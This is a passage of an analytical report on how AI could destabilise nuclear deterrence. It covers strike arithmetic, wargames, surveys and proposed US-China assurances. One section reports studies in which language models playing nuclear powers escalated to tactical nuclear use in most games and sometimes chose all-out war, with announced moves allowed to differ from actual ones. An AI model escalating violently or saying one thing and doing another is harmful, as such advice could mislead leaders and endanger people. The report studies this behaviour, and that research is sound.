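| **Chance that at least one survives** | Almost 100% | 95% |
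| **Warheads that get through the shield, on average** | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| **Chance that at least one gets through** | 78% | 26% |

If 15 warheads in an arsenal of 300 survived a first strike, they could destroy several major cities, which should deter almost any government in peacetime. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026) summarizes their similar view that a 95 percent effective strike would change little, because the remaining 5 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do vast damage. Three surviving warheads would probably deter most governments too. Without a shield, an attacker would need to be 99.98 percent effective against each warhead to have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 300.

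In practice, warheads on the same submarine survive or are destroyed together. If 60 of the 300 are on five submarines, an attacker that misses one submarine leaves 12 warheads. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of sinking each submarine will miss at least one 23 percent of the time, and with a 99 percent chance, 5 percent of the time. Complete success is therefore more likely than the table suggests, but a single failure leaves more warheads.

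Even a 95 percent effective strike could look attractive in a crisis. If the stronger state believes war is coming anyway, it will compare the 15 warheads it would face after striking first with the 300 it might face if it waited. The weaker state has a similar incentive to strike first, since it could use all 300 warheads by attacking first but only 15 after being attacked.

### Fear of a strike that might not work

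A government may fear a disarming strike that its rival could never carry out. Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the effect of AI on stability depends more on leaders' beliefs and expectations than on the technology. The collection's editors conclude that fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike were a "technical fantasy". Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified worries could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

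A leader would want to be nearly sure of success before launching hundreds of nuclear weapons, but a much smaller chance of success would be enough to frighten the target. In the earlier example, an 18 percent chance of having to submit justified a nuclear threat. Fearon's point that nobody can test a disarming strike is therefore a strong reason for the stronger state not to attempt one, though it may not reassure the weaker state.

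Evidence that might correct such fears is hard to obtain. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how American and British weather aircraft detected a secret Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. A rival that trains an AI system to recognize missile launchers in satellite images leaves no such trace. Mueller adds that AI companies have strong incentives to encourage high expectations of the technology, which attract investment.

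*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a leading state with effective missile defense might also feel pressure to strike before its rivals developed the same protection.

Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a disarming strike in cold blood just because the odds have improved. He is more worried about mutual fear during an intense crisis. He also suggests that hacking could make war slightly less likely, because a government that suspects intruders in its own military networks will have less confidence in any complicated operation.

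### What a fearful state might do first

A state that worries about its deterrent can try to strengthen it before considering nuclear war, as Russia did with Poseidon. LawAI expects countries to adopt high-risk strategies to keep their nuclear threats credible. Many of these measures would make a disarming strike less likely to succeed, but they could also make a crisis harder to control.

| Response | How it protects the deterrent | How it could worsen a crisis |
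|---|---|---|
| **More warheads** | With 600 warheads, 6 survive a 99% effective strike instead of 3 | The rival may fear a larger first strike, or attack before the new weapons are ready |
| **Dispersal** | The attacker has more places to search | Moving weapons can look like preparation for an attack, and leaders may have less control over scattered crews |
| **Launch on warning** | Missiles leave before the attack arrives | A false alarm could start a nuclear war |
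| **Automatic retaliation** | It works even if the leaders are dead | Nobody may be able to stop a mistaken launch |
| **Attacks on satellites** | The rival loses track of mobile launchers | The rival may think a nuclear attack has begun |
| **Weapons hidden in the rival's country** | They bypass missile defenses | Finding one during a crisis could convince the rival that war had started |

Dispersed forces would count as an improvement on Kent's index. The danger comes mostly from dispersing them during a crisis, when the rival has to guess why they are moving. A state could avoid some of this danger by keeping more of its forces dispersed all the time, although that costs more. Building more warheads is also expensive, and Pimpale warns that a state behind in AI might pay more for each new missile silo than its rival pays for the means to defeat it.

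Launch on warning is likely to appeal to a frightened government because it requires little new construction. Lalwani puts the flight time of most land-based missiles between the United States and Russia or China at roughly 30 minutes. If a government needs 5 minutes to confirm an attack and 4 to launch its own missiles, its leaders have 21 minutes to decide. Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometers in 10 minutes, which would leave the leaders 1 minute to decide.

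Suppose a convincing false alarm occurs once every 20 years on average. If leaders with 21 minutes to decide would recognize it as false 99 percent of the time, the chance of a mistaken launch over 30 years is about 1.5 percent. If leaders with 1 minute would recognize it only 80 percent of the time, the chance is 26 percent. Hackers could increase the danger by interfering with the warning system, even if they only wanted to delay retaliation.

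A government with so little time might hand the launch decision to a machine. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that humans will remain in control, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so. They cite the Soviet "Dead Hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. They also warn that adversaries could manipulate the AI systems.

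### What Delaney's estimates measure

Delaney offers rough probabilities for a confrontation in which the United States leads in AI and China tries to stop it. Each estimate assumes that the claims before it are true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to be almost completely disempowered if only the United States develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
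| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent. This is one analyst's judgment of how likely sabotage is to slow AI development, and it is little help in estimating the odds of nuclear war. Delaney's list of possible attacks runs from hacking, through assassinations and missile strikes, to nuclear explosions high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the country. Delaney thinks each is much less likely than the one before, and hacking alone could make the second claim true.

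The same numbers imply a 17 percent chance that China delays American AI and the United States does not back down. Most of the risk of nuclear war probably lies in those cases, but many of them might involve nothing worse than continued hacking.

Delaney also describes how a non-nuclear attack could cause a nuclear war by mistake. China seems to have no missile that could reach the continental United States and that Americans would recognize as non-nuclear. If hacking failed and China fired conventional missiles at American data centers, the US government might have to decide how to respond before it learned whether the missiles were nuclear.

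### Nuclear powers with no AI project

Small arsenals would lose their deterrent value first. If a state has 50 warheads, a 99 percent effective strike has a 60 percent chance of destroying them all. If the attacker also has the 90 percent effective shield, the chance that at least one warhead reaches its target is 5 percent, compared with 26 percent for the state with 300. Winter-Levy says that the United States is discussing a missile defense system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, which might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. North Korea could therefore have good reason to fear for its deterrent while China and Russia were still secure.

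A state like North Korea cannot protect itself by racing ahead in AI, because it has no leading AI project. It could try sabotage, seek protection from a stronger ally or rely on more dangerous nuclear policies. Its nuclear threats might be believable even from a weak position because, as Fearon points out, Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than the United States, China or South Korea cares about removing him. That also gives other governments little reason to attack him, provided he doesn't conclude that they are about to.

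Russia has little prospect of competing in AI but has a much larger arsenal than North Korea. A strike that destroyed 99 percent of 3,000 warheads would leave 30, so Russia could wait longer than North Korea before taking drastic steps. But even if the United States built satellites only to track Chinese launchers, they would also pass over Russia and North Korea, and both might respond by preparing their missiles to launch more quickly.

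## What wargames, surveys and simulations have found

No government is known to have watched a rival come within weeks of a decisive AI system. Researchers therefore study how people might behave in that situation through wargames, in which players make decisions in an invented crisis. Recently they have also used language models as players.

### Experts in a race to AGI

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, in which players acted as senior officials advising the US president. Players first heard that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Next, a leading American company asked for government support, saying it had reached what it considered AGI.

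Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Their beliefs about that advantage also affected how seriously players took options that might help American AI but undermine crisis stability with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, options that roughly correspond to striking and sprinting. Players who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

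This pattern fits the prediction in the RAND study of preventive attack that the danger will be greatest when leaders believe that AGI will be decisive. But the players came with their own beliefs, so someone who already distrusted China might both expect AGI to be decisive and prefer confrontation, without one view causing the other. A stricter test would randomly give half the players an intelligence report that the advantage would last, and the other half a report that it would fade. The players also advised only the American side, so the exercise provides no evidence about how Chinese officials would react.

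Two Moonshots is one of nine scenarios in a RAND series for policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Girven, writing for RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, reports 52 two-hour runs across the series, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That averages 13 or 14 players per run, so about 80 people took part in the six Two Moonshots runs if those runs were typical.

Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction, and the exercise may be most useful for showing what officials would want to know. Players had to judge whether China's 12-month schedule was realistic and whether the American company really had AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Two officials with the same intelligence report could therefore disagree about whether there was still time to wait.

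RAND has also built Breakwater, a game about the US-China AI rivalry, and published an overview of it in 2026, *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. In the subtitle, RAND calls the results "initial observations," which are better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them.

In the game Intelligence Rising, teams typically represent technology companies and governments, such as those of China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI." The game's developers have grown more concerned about this over time. MAIM relies on followers having this motive to strike, and in Intelligence Rising the motive emerged from play.

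However, "sometimes" leaves the frequency unclear, and the developers designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Players who have just spent hours hearing about those risks may be more willing to use force than a cabinet would be.

### A randomized test with an uncertain rival

*Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled experiment that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green State, which had promised to defend a small ally against Purple State. Both Green and Purple had a nuclear second-strike capability.

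CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that only one group knew how far Purple had built AI into its military and intelligence services. Purple's moves were fixed in advance and grew more violent over three rounds. By the third, Purple had struck Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases with conventional weapons and was threatening to use nuclear ones. In the first round, players chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.

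The two groups' first-round choices did not differ significantly. Both combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure and looked for ways to calm the crisis. The group that was unsure about Purple's AI used diplomacy more, because its members wanted to clear up the uncertainty. In Schelling's model, by contrast, uncertainty about a rival can make an attack more likely.

CSIS concluded that the level of a rival's AI had no observable effect on strategy. But the experiment varied whether players knew that level, so it is better evidence about the effect of uncertainty than about how players would respond to a stronger or weaker rival. It was also too small to rule out even a large effect. If 20 percent of one group chose an option, the experiment had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if about 70 percent of the other group chose it. The players also discussed the crisis in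 their groups, so their choices were not fully independent.

Even a much larger version of the experiment would not settle whether a state would attack a rival's AI project. Purple used AI to process intelligence and help run its forces, and nothing suggested that it was about to defeat Green's nuclear deterrent, so Green was not under pressure to attack before losing that deterrent. The experiment offers some reassurance about ordinary military AI, but players might behave very differently if they expected their deterrent to fail within months.

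### Language models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only the affected model was told that this was an accident.

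At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. The table shows how often each model crossed each threshold.

| Share of the model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear signaling, such as alerts** | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| **Tactical nuclear use** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Threat of strategic attack** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
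| **All-out nuclear war** | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 was less reckless than the bottom row suggests. Both times it reached all-out war, it had chosen a lesser action that the accident rule raised to the maximum. Only Gemini chose all-out war, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. In another game in that scenario, Claude recognized that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and de-escalated. The situation Schelling described was therefore not enough by itself to produce an attack.

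No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats achieved little, as the opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. In the earlier example, where a nuclear threat had a 60 percent chance of stopping a rival and a 10 percent chance of leading to war, a government should make one if it saw more than an 18 percent chance of having to submit. If the threat worked only 25 percent of the time, with the same chance of war, that threshold would rise to 36 percent.

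### Deadlines and closing windows

Payne's tournament is most relevant to AI deterrence for what it suggests about time pressure. Twelve of its 21 games had a deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games and never won against another model. With one, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of the time. Opponents that had predicted restraint from its earlier behavior failed to anticipate the escalation.

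This looks like the behavior of a state whose window of opportunity is closing, but Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of the rest of the story. A game that ends at a deadline also removes some reasons for restraint, because a model that uses nuclear weapons on the last turn faces no retaliation, while a government would have to face the consequences.

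In several games, the models were told that one power was rising and the other declining. Payne found reasoning about windows of opportunity, and about acting before the balance shifted, in all of these games. In one, Claude, playing the aggressor, wrote that it had limited time before its position got worse and had to seize the opportunity. As the declining power, it expressed concern that looking weak would invite challenges elsewhere. These are recognizable versions of the motives in Fearon's account of preventive war.

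Payne treats this as strong support for theories of power transition. However, some of the reasoning came from the instructions. Claude's output quoted a line from its scenario, "this opportunity may not come again," and concluded that it should press its advantage. Because the prompt supplied that premise, the output doesn't show that the model arrived at a motive for preventive war independently. A better test would remove the line from half the games and compare the results.

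League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found how much the details of a scenario might matter. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, and let them set their own goals. The players avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

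League and Dawson suggest that escalation may be driven by the goal a model is assigned, not by its disposition. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie have blamed training data, which they think contain far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version of their games only a few times, and the games differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players had no assigned goals at first, and they could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson say they cannot tell which difference mattered.

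### Why models are poor stand-ins for leaders

These results show how particular models behaved under particular instructions. Language models learn from what people have written about nuclear crises, including a large Cold War literature that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Unlike a human leader, a model has no family in the target area and no army that might disobey. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and that models may not share it. The prompts also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of the models were playing that role.

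Payne cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same kind of US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the way the researchers framed the scenario strongly affected the models' behavior.

The results matter if governments ask such models for advice, though a leader could still reject it. A model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline might recommend a strike when an official tells it that a rival will have superintelligence in three weeks. Payne therefore recommends testing models under different kinds of time pressure.

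### What members of the public say

In 2026 a researcher ran two small randomized survey experiments with people in the United States to test whether two exercises would change support for international cooperation on AI. The first, with 39 respondents, asked people whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI. The second, with 40 respondents, asked people to imagine that they were the US president and decide whether to authorize a preemptive military strike on China after an AI breakthrough. Neither exercise changed support significantly.

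Support for cooperation was already high: agreement that a joint international project would be better than a race averaged between 5.6 and 6.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 90 percent of conservatives and 20 percent of liberals authorized the strike, even though the two groups' views on cooperation were statistically indistinguishable. People who want cooperation in general may therefore still choose to attack in a crisis.

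The percentages come from very few people. If half of the 40 respondents saw the crisis scenario, and that half was split evenly between conservatives and liberals, then 9 of 10 conservatives and 2 of 10 liberals chose to strike. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to almost 100 percent for conservatives, and from 3 to 56 percent for liberals. The political divide is probably real, but the sample is too small to measure its size. Respondents also answered alone, without generals to warn them about retaliation or allies to object.

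According to Payne, other recent survey experiments suggest that people may find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system backs it, because humans have less control over whether to carry it out. This finding supports the logic of automatic retaliation, but the experiments did not measure willingness to attack an AI project.

### Estimating the risk of a rare attack

Preemptive wars have been rare, and small studies are bad at measuring rare events. If 2 percent of AI crises led to an attack, six realistic runs of such a crisis would have an 89 percent chance of containing no attack. Even 52 peaceful runs would be consistent with a risk as high as 5.6 percent.

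Detecting what raises a small risk is harder still. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a condition doubled the risk from 2 to 4 percent, researchers would need about 1,100 crises with the condition and 1,100 without it. No one could recruit enough experienced officials for that. Language models could play that many games, as Payne points out, but this would only give a precise estimate of how often the models attack.

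League and Dawson note that wargames give players a strong push toward action that real crises lack. Players come to make decisions, and they get bored if they do nothing for three rounds. Adding more human players would not remove this bias. A game in which a fifth of the teams attack therefore doesn't imply that a fifth of governments would.

Such games can still show what makes an attack more likely if researchers vary one thing at a time. If telling players that AGI would bring a lasting advantage raised the share who attacked from 20 to 40 percent, about 80 independent players in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Researchers could also vary how long players had to respond, or whether they could inspect the rival's project. Before using AI players for more of this work, researchers would have to show that the models respond to these changes as people do. They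 can check that for choices people often make in wargames, such as sending a warning or imposing sanctions, but not for a real decision to attack a rival's AI project.

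## Assurances that reduce the reasons to strike or sprint

A follower attacks a leader's AI project when waiting looks worse. The leader can respond by making an attack less likely to work, threatening to punish one, or making it safer for the follower to wait. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller calls these approaches "protect and preempt," "threaten and respond," and "reassure and reward." They are versions of denial, punishment and reassurance.

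In the earlier example of two exposed AI projects, a state attacked if it expected to lose more than 62.5 by leaving its rival's project alone. An attack had an 80 percent chance of success and brought other losses of 10, in addition to the risk to the attacker's own project. The table shows how each approach could stop a follower from attacking when it expects to lose 100 by waiting.

| Approach | Example | Expected loss from waiting | Threshold for attack |
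|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | | 100 | 62.5 |
| **Denial** | An attack's chance of success falls to 40% | 100 | 125 |
| **Punishment** | The attacker's other losses rise to 50 | 100 | 112.5 |
| **Reassurance** | The follower becomes less afraid of the leader's success | 60 | 62.5 |

Any of the three changes would prevent the attack in this example, but denial and punishment have drawbacks. A leader pays for most protection in advance, and an attacker can still strike whatever weak point remains. Threatening to sabotage the follower's project in return may not deter a state that is losing the race and, as Mueller puts it, might gladly trade its rook for the leader's queen. Larger threats are hard to believe when the attack is small or deniable.

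Reassurance matters most when a state is desperate. Mueller cites Japan, which began a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders could not accept the alternative. He thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly. He suggests that the United States could be more open about its aims or let American and Chinese companies develop some AI together. Even a project shared only with US allies might reassure China, if Chinese leaders thought the allies would restrain the United States.

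These measures can conflict with the other two approaches. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion but also improve the rival's ability to attack. Mueller warns that a country's reputation changes slowly and that foreign governments will believe its actions over its words. He expects rewards to work best when they continue over time and depend on good behavior.

### Promises that cost something to make or break

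*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, is the most detailed study of what such reassurance would require. It examines how the United States could convince rivals that, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, it would not use AI to threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling."

One obstacle is a form of the commitment problem. A promise made today has to hold after AI has made the United States far stronger, when other countries may have little power to punish a breach. The other is that a government's aims can change. An election could bring in more aggressive leaders, or the same leaders could become more ambitious once domination became possible.

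Governments often try to make promises believable by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest discuss four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | When the state pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later, if it breaks the promise | The president publicly promises that American AI will respect other countries' sovereignty |
| **Sunk cost** | Now, whatever it does later | The government funds research on making AI models follow that rule |
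| **Installment cost** | Later, whatever it does | The government commits to funding the research every year |
| **Reducible cost** | Now, with the money or assets returned if it keeps the promise | The government places AI chips in a country that could seize them |

Sunk and installment costs cannot show that a state is peaceful, because an aggressive state has more reason to bear them. Suppose the leader would lose 20 from a preventive attack. A peaceful leader would bear costs of up to 20 to avoid the attack. An aggressive leader that expected to gain 100 by dominating its rival would bear up to 120, because the attack would also deprive it of that gain. Any cost too high for the aggressive leader would therefore be too high for the peaceful one.

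Tying hands can work even if the rival never learns which kind of leader it faces, but only if the leader would lose more than it gained by breaking the promise. If domination is worth 100 and a ruined reputation is a loss of 10, an aggressive leader still gains 90 by breaking its word, and only a loss of more than 100 would deter it. In a 2025 survey experiment, which Patell and Guest cite, M. Takei concluded that the threat of reputational damage can make assurances credible, but the experiment could not test a state that no longer needed other countries' goodwill.

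Congress could make the promise harder to break by requiring the president to consult it before using force. The law would have to cover AI-assisted first strikes, which might involve no troops and be over in hours. A 2014 bill that never passed applied only to combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were nearly ready.

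If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips in the last row of the table, so the loss would be material rather than reputational. The United States could use the chips remotely in the meantime, so they could stay abroad indefinitely. But they would have to be worth as much to the United States as domination, and AI might make them less important. A deposit of $1 trillion is about 3 percent of an economy of roughly $30 trillion, but only 0.3 percent of one ten times larger. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today.

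### When partial reassurance is enough

The rival does not need to be certain that it is safe. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival holds back as long as

Chance that the leader will crush it ≤ cost of attacking / cost of being crushed

If the rival would lose 20 by attacking and 100 by being crushed, it holds back when it puts the chance of being crushed at 20 percent or less. How much reassurance it needs depends on what else it doubts.

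| | A rival sure of American power | A rival unsure of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that a decisive advantage is possible** | 100% | 50% |
| **Chance that the United States gets it, if possible** | 100% | 60% |
| **Chance that the United States would use it to crush the rival** | 80% | 80% |
| **Overall danger** | 80% | 24% |
| **Hostile intent must seem no more likely than** | 20% | 67% |

The rival on the left would need to change its mind almost completely about American intentions, while the rival on the right needs only modest reassurance, which several weak measures together might provide. If the rival on the right also expected to catch up within a few years, the promise would need to last only until then.

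By the same calculation, if the rival would lose 5 rather than 20 by committing sabotage, it holds back only when the danger is at or below 5 percent. Even the unsure rival would then hold back only if it put the chance of hostile intent below 17 percent. Assurances that prevent a war may therefore fail to prevent hacking.

Changes of government make the threshold harder to meet. Suppose the current American government would certainly keep its word, but each of the next two presidential elections has a 15 percent chance of producing a government that would break it. The chance of getting at least one such government is 28 percent. If attacking had a cost of 20, a rival that was sure of American power would attack even though it fully trusted the current president. Regular talks could help by giving the rival fresh evidence about each new government.

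The rival may also doubt that a promise by the US government covers American companies. According to a study that Patell and Guest quote, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power. The government would therefore need to state in its assurance what it could do with systems that private companies had built.

Believable assurances would also weaken the follower's reason to sprint, because losing would be less frightening. In the earlier *Racing to the Precipice* example, halving the enmity between the rivals cut the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero when the leader was six months ahead. Tan's proposal to share the prize relies on a similar effect.

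### Giving up the ability to crush a rival

A "foreclosure guarantee" would make trampling very difficult or impossible, so the rival would not have to trust the leader's intentions. For example, the United States could build AI systems that lacked the most threatening military abilities or refused to use them to violate another country's sovereignty, whoever gave the order.

Weapons could have similar limits. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields," which could fire only in response to an attack. A simpler version would be a missile that disabled itself on entering the rival's airspace. It would need to detect only its own location, whereas an active shield would have to detect whether a war had started. The owner might try to trigger the shield falsely to launch a first strike, and the rival might try to keep it from detecting a real attack.

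The guarantee would have to cover nearly everything that could be used to crush the rival. A leader with one restricted AI system might secretly have another, or use the restricted one to build an unrestricted successor. Ordinary scientific research by AI might also lead to new weapons. A rule that each system had to pass on to its successor could close some of these gaps, but Patell and Guest warn that it might also lock in harmful or mistaken goals. Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse even simple forbidden requests.

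A weaker guarantee could still help if it made a first strike likely to fail. The United States showed this kind of restraint at some points in the Cold War by designing its nuclear forces for stability instead of for the best chance of winning a war. Patell and Guest cite this in reply to the objection that reassuring an adversary is an undue concession. The United States would also benefit because it would be less likely to be attacked.

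### Mutual pledges or the threat of sabotage

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Unlike the promise in *Demonstrating Restraint*, this one limits what a frightened state may do now, before anyone has a decisive advantage. It is part of his Resilient Equilibrium strategy, which also calls for close intelligence on rival projects and enough investment to avoid falling behind.

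A pledge would give the leader less reason to rush if the leader believed it. In an earlier example, a leader facing a 10 percent monthly risk of sabotage did best to skip three months of safety tests, while one facing a 5 percent risk did best to run them. The call for continued investment could weaken the pledge's effect. If both countries insist on not falling behind, each will treat the other's progress as a reason to speed up.

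Hendrycks and Khoja think that states cannot trust such promises. They write that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They also doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without the means to detect and stop violations. In their view, the threat of sabotage can lead to cooperation because it gives states a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise avoid. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately.

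Mazarr concedes that pledges alone would not remove American and Chinese fears, and Hendrycks and Khoja also want the two sides to talk. They disagree mainly about how suddenly power will shift. If superintelligence arrives in many small steps, as Mazarr expects, the country that is behind could respond to a broken promise while it still had the power to do so. He reports that Chinese experts do not currently see a decisive defeat approaching, but acknowledges that a single dramatic threshold could change this.

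If automated research instead produces the sudden leap that Hendrycks and Khoja fear, little would hold the leader to a promise about what it will do afterward. The threat of sabotage cannot enforce that promise, because the follower has to carry out the sabotage before the leap. It can, however, enforce a promise about development, such as keeping humans in charge of AI research.

They also disagree about how threats affect negotiations. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues predicted that MAIM would lead each side to watch the other with near paranoia. Iran's experience offers some support for both views. It accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015 after years of sanctions and sabotage, which may have helped produce the agreement. After the attacks of June 2025, it suspended cooperation with inspectors, which made its program harder to monitor.

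The two proposals are partly compatible. Schelling held that a threat deters only if the other side also believes it will be left alone when it complies. China could promise not to interfere with American AI projects as long as humans directed the research, and keep the threat of sabotage for projects that crossed that line. This promise would give American developers a reason to choose human-directed research even though it is slower, but China would still need a way to verify that they had.

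### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) notes that this was the last official AI dialogue for more than two years. In November 2024 the two presidents also agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

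When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement on May 19, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi made a state visit to Washington in September, which the White House describes in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to use the term "super intelligence," as The Korea Times reports in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

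Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the same meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

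The incident channel could reduce the danger of false alarms. If a Chinese training run failed for no obvious reason, Chinese officials could ask their American counterparts before retaliating. A saboteur would deny involvement, so the channel would help most with accidents and attacks by third parties. Keeping humans involved in military decisions would make an automated launch less likely, but it would not stop a president from ordering a first strike.

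None of these reported commitments includes the two promises that matter most for crisis stability. The United States has not promised to leave China's government alone if it gains a decisive advantage, and neither country has promised not to sabotage the other's AI projects. The commitments are also easy to make and to break. Their main value may be in giving officials a way to negotiate stronger ones.

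The talks are some evidence against Hendrycks and Khoja's view of how cooperation begins, because neither government had publicly adopted a policy of sabotaging the other's AI. The lack of agreed inspections is consistent with their view that states will not accept intrusive measures without stronger pressure.

Other American actions may weaken the reassurance. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after Shenzhen. Mueller also advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate AI's military potential to an insecure rival. Trump's declaration that whoever wins AI wins goes against this advice, and Chinese officials may give it more weight than the new channel.
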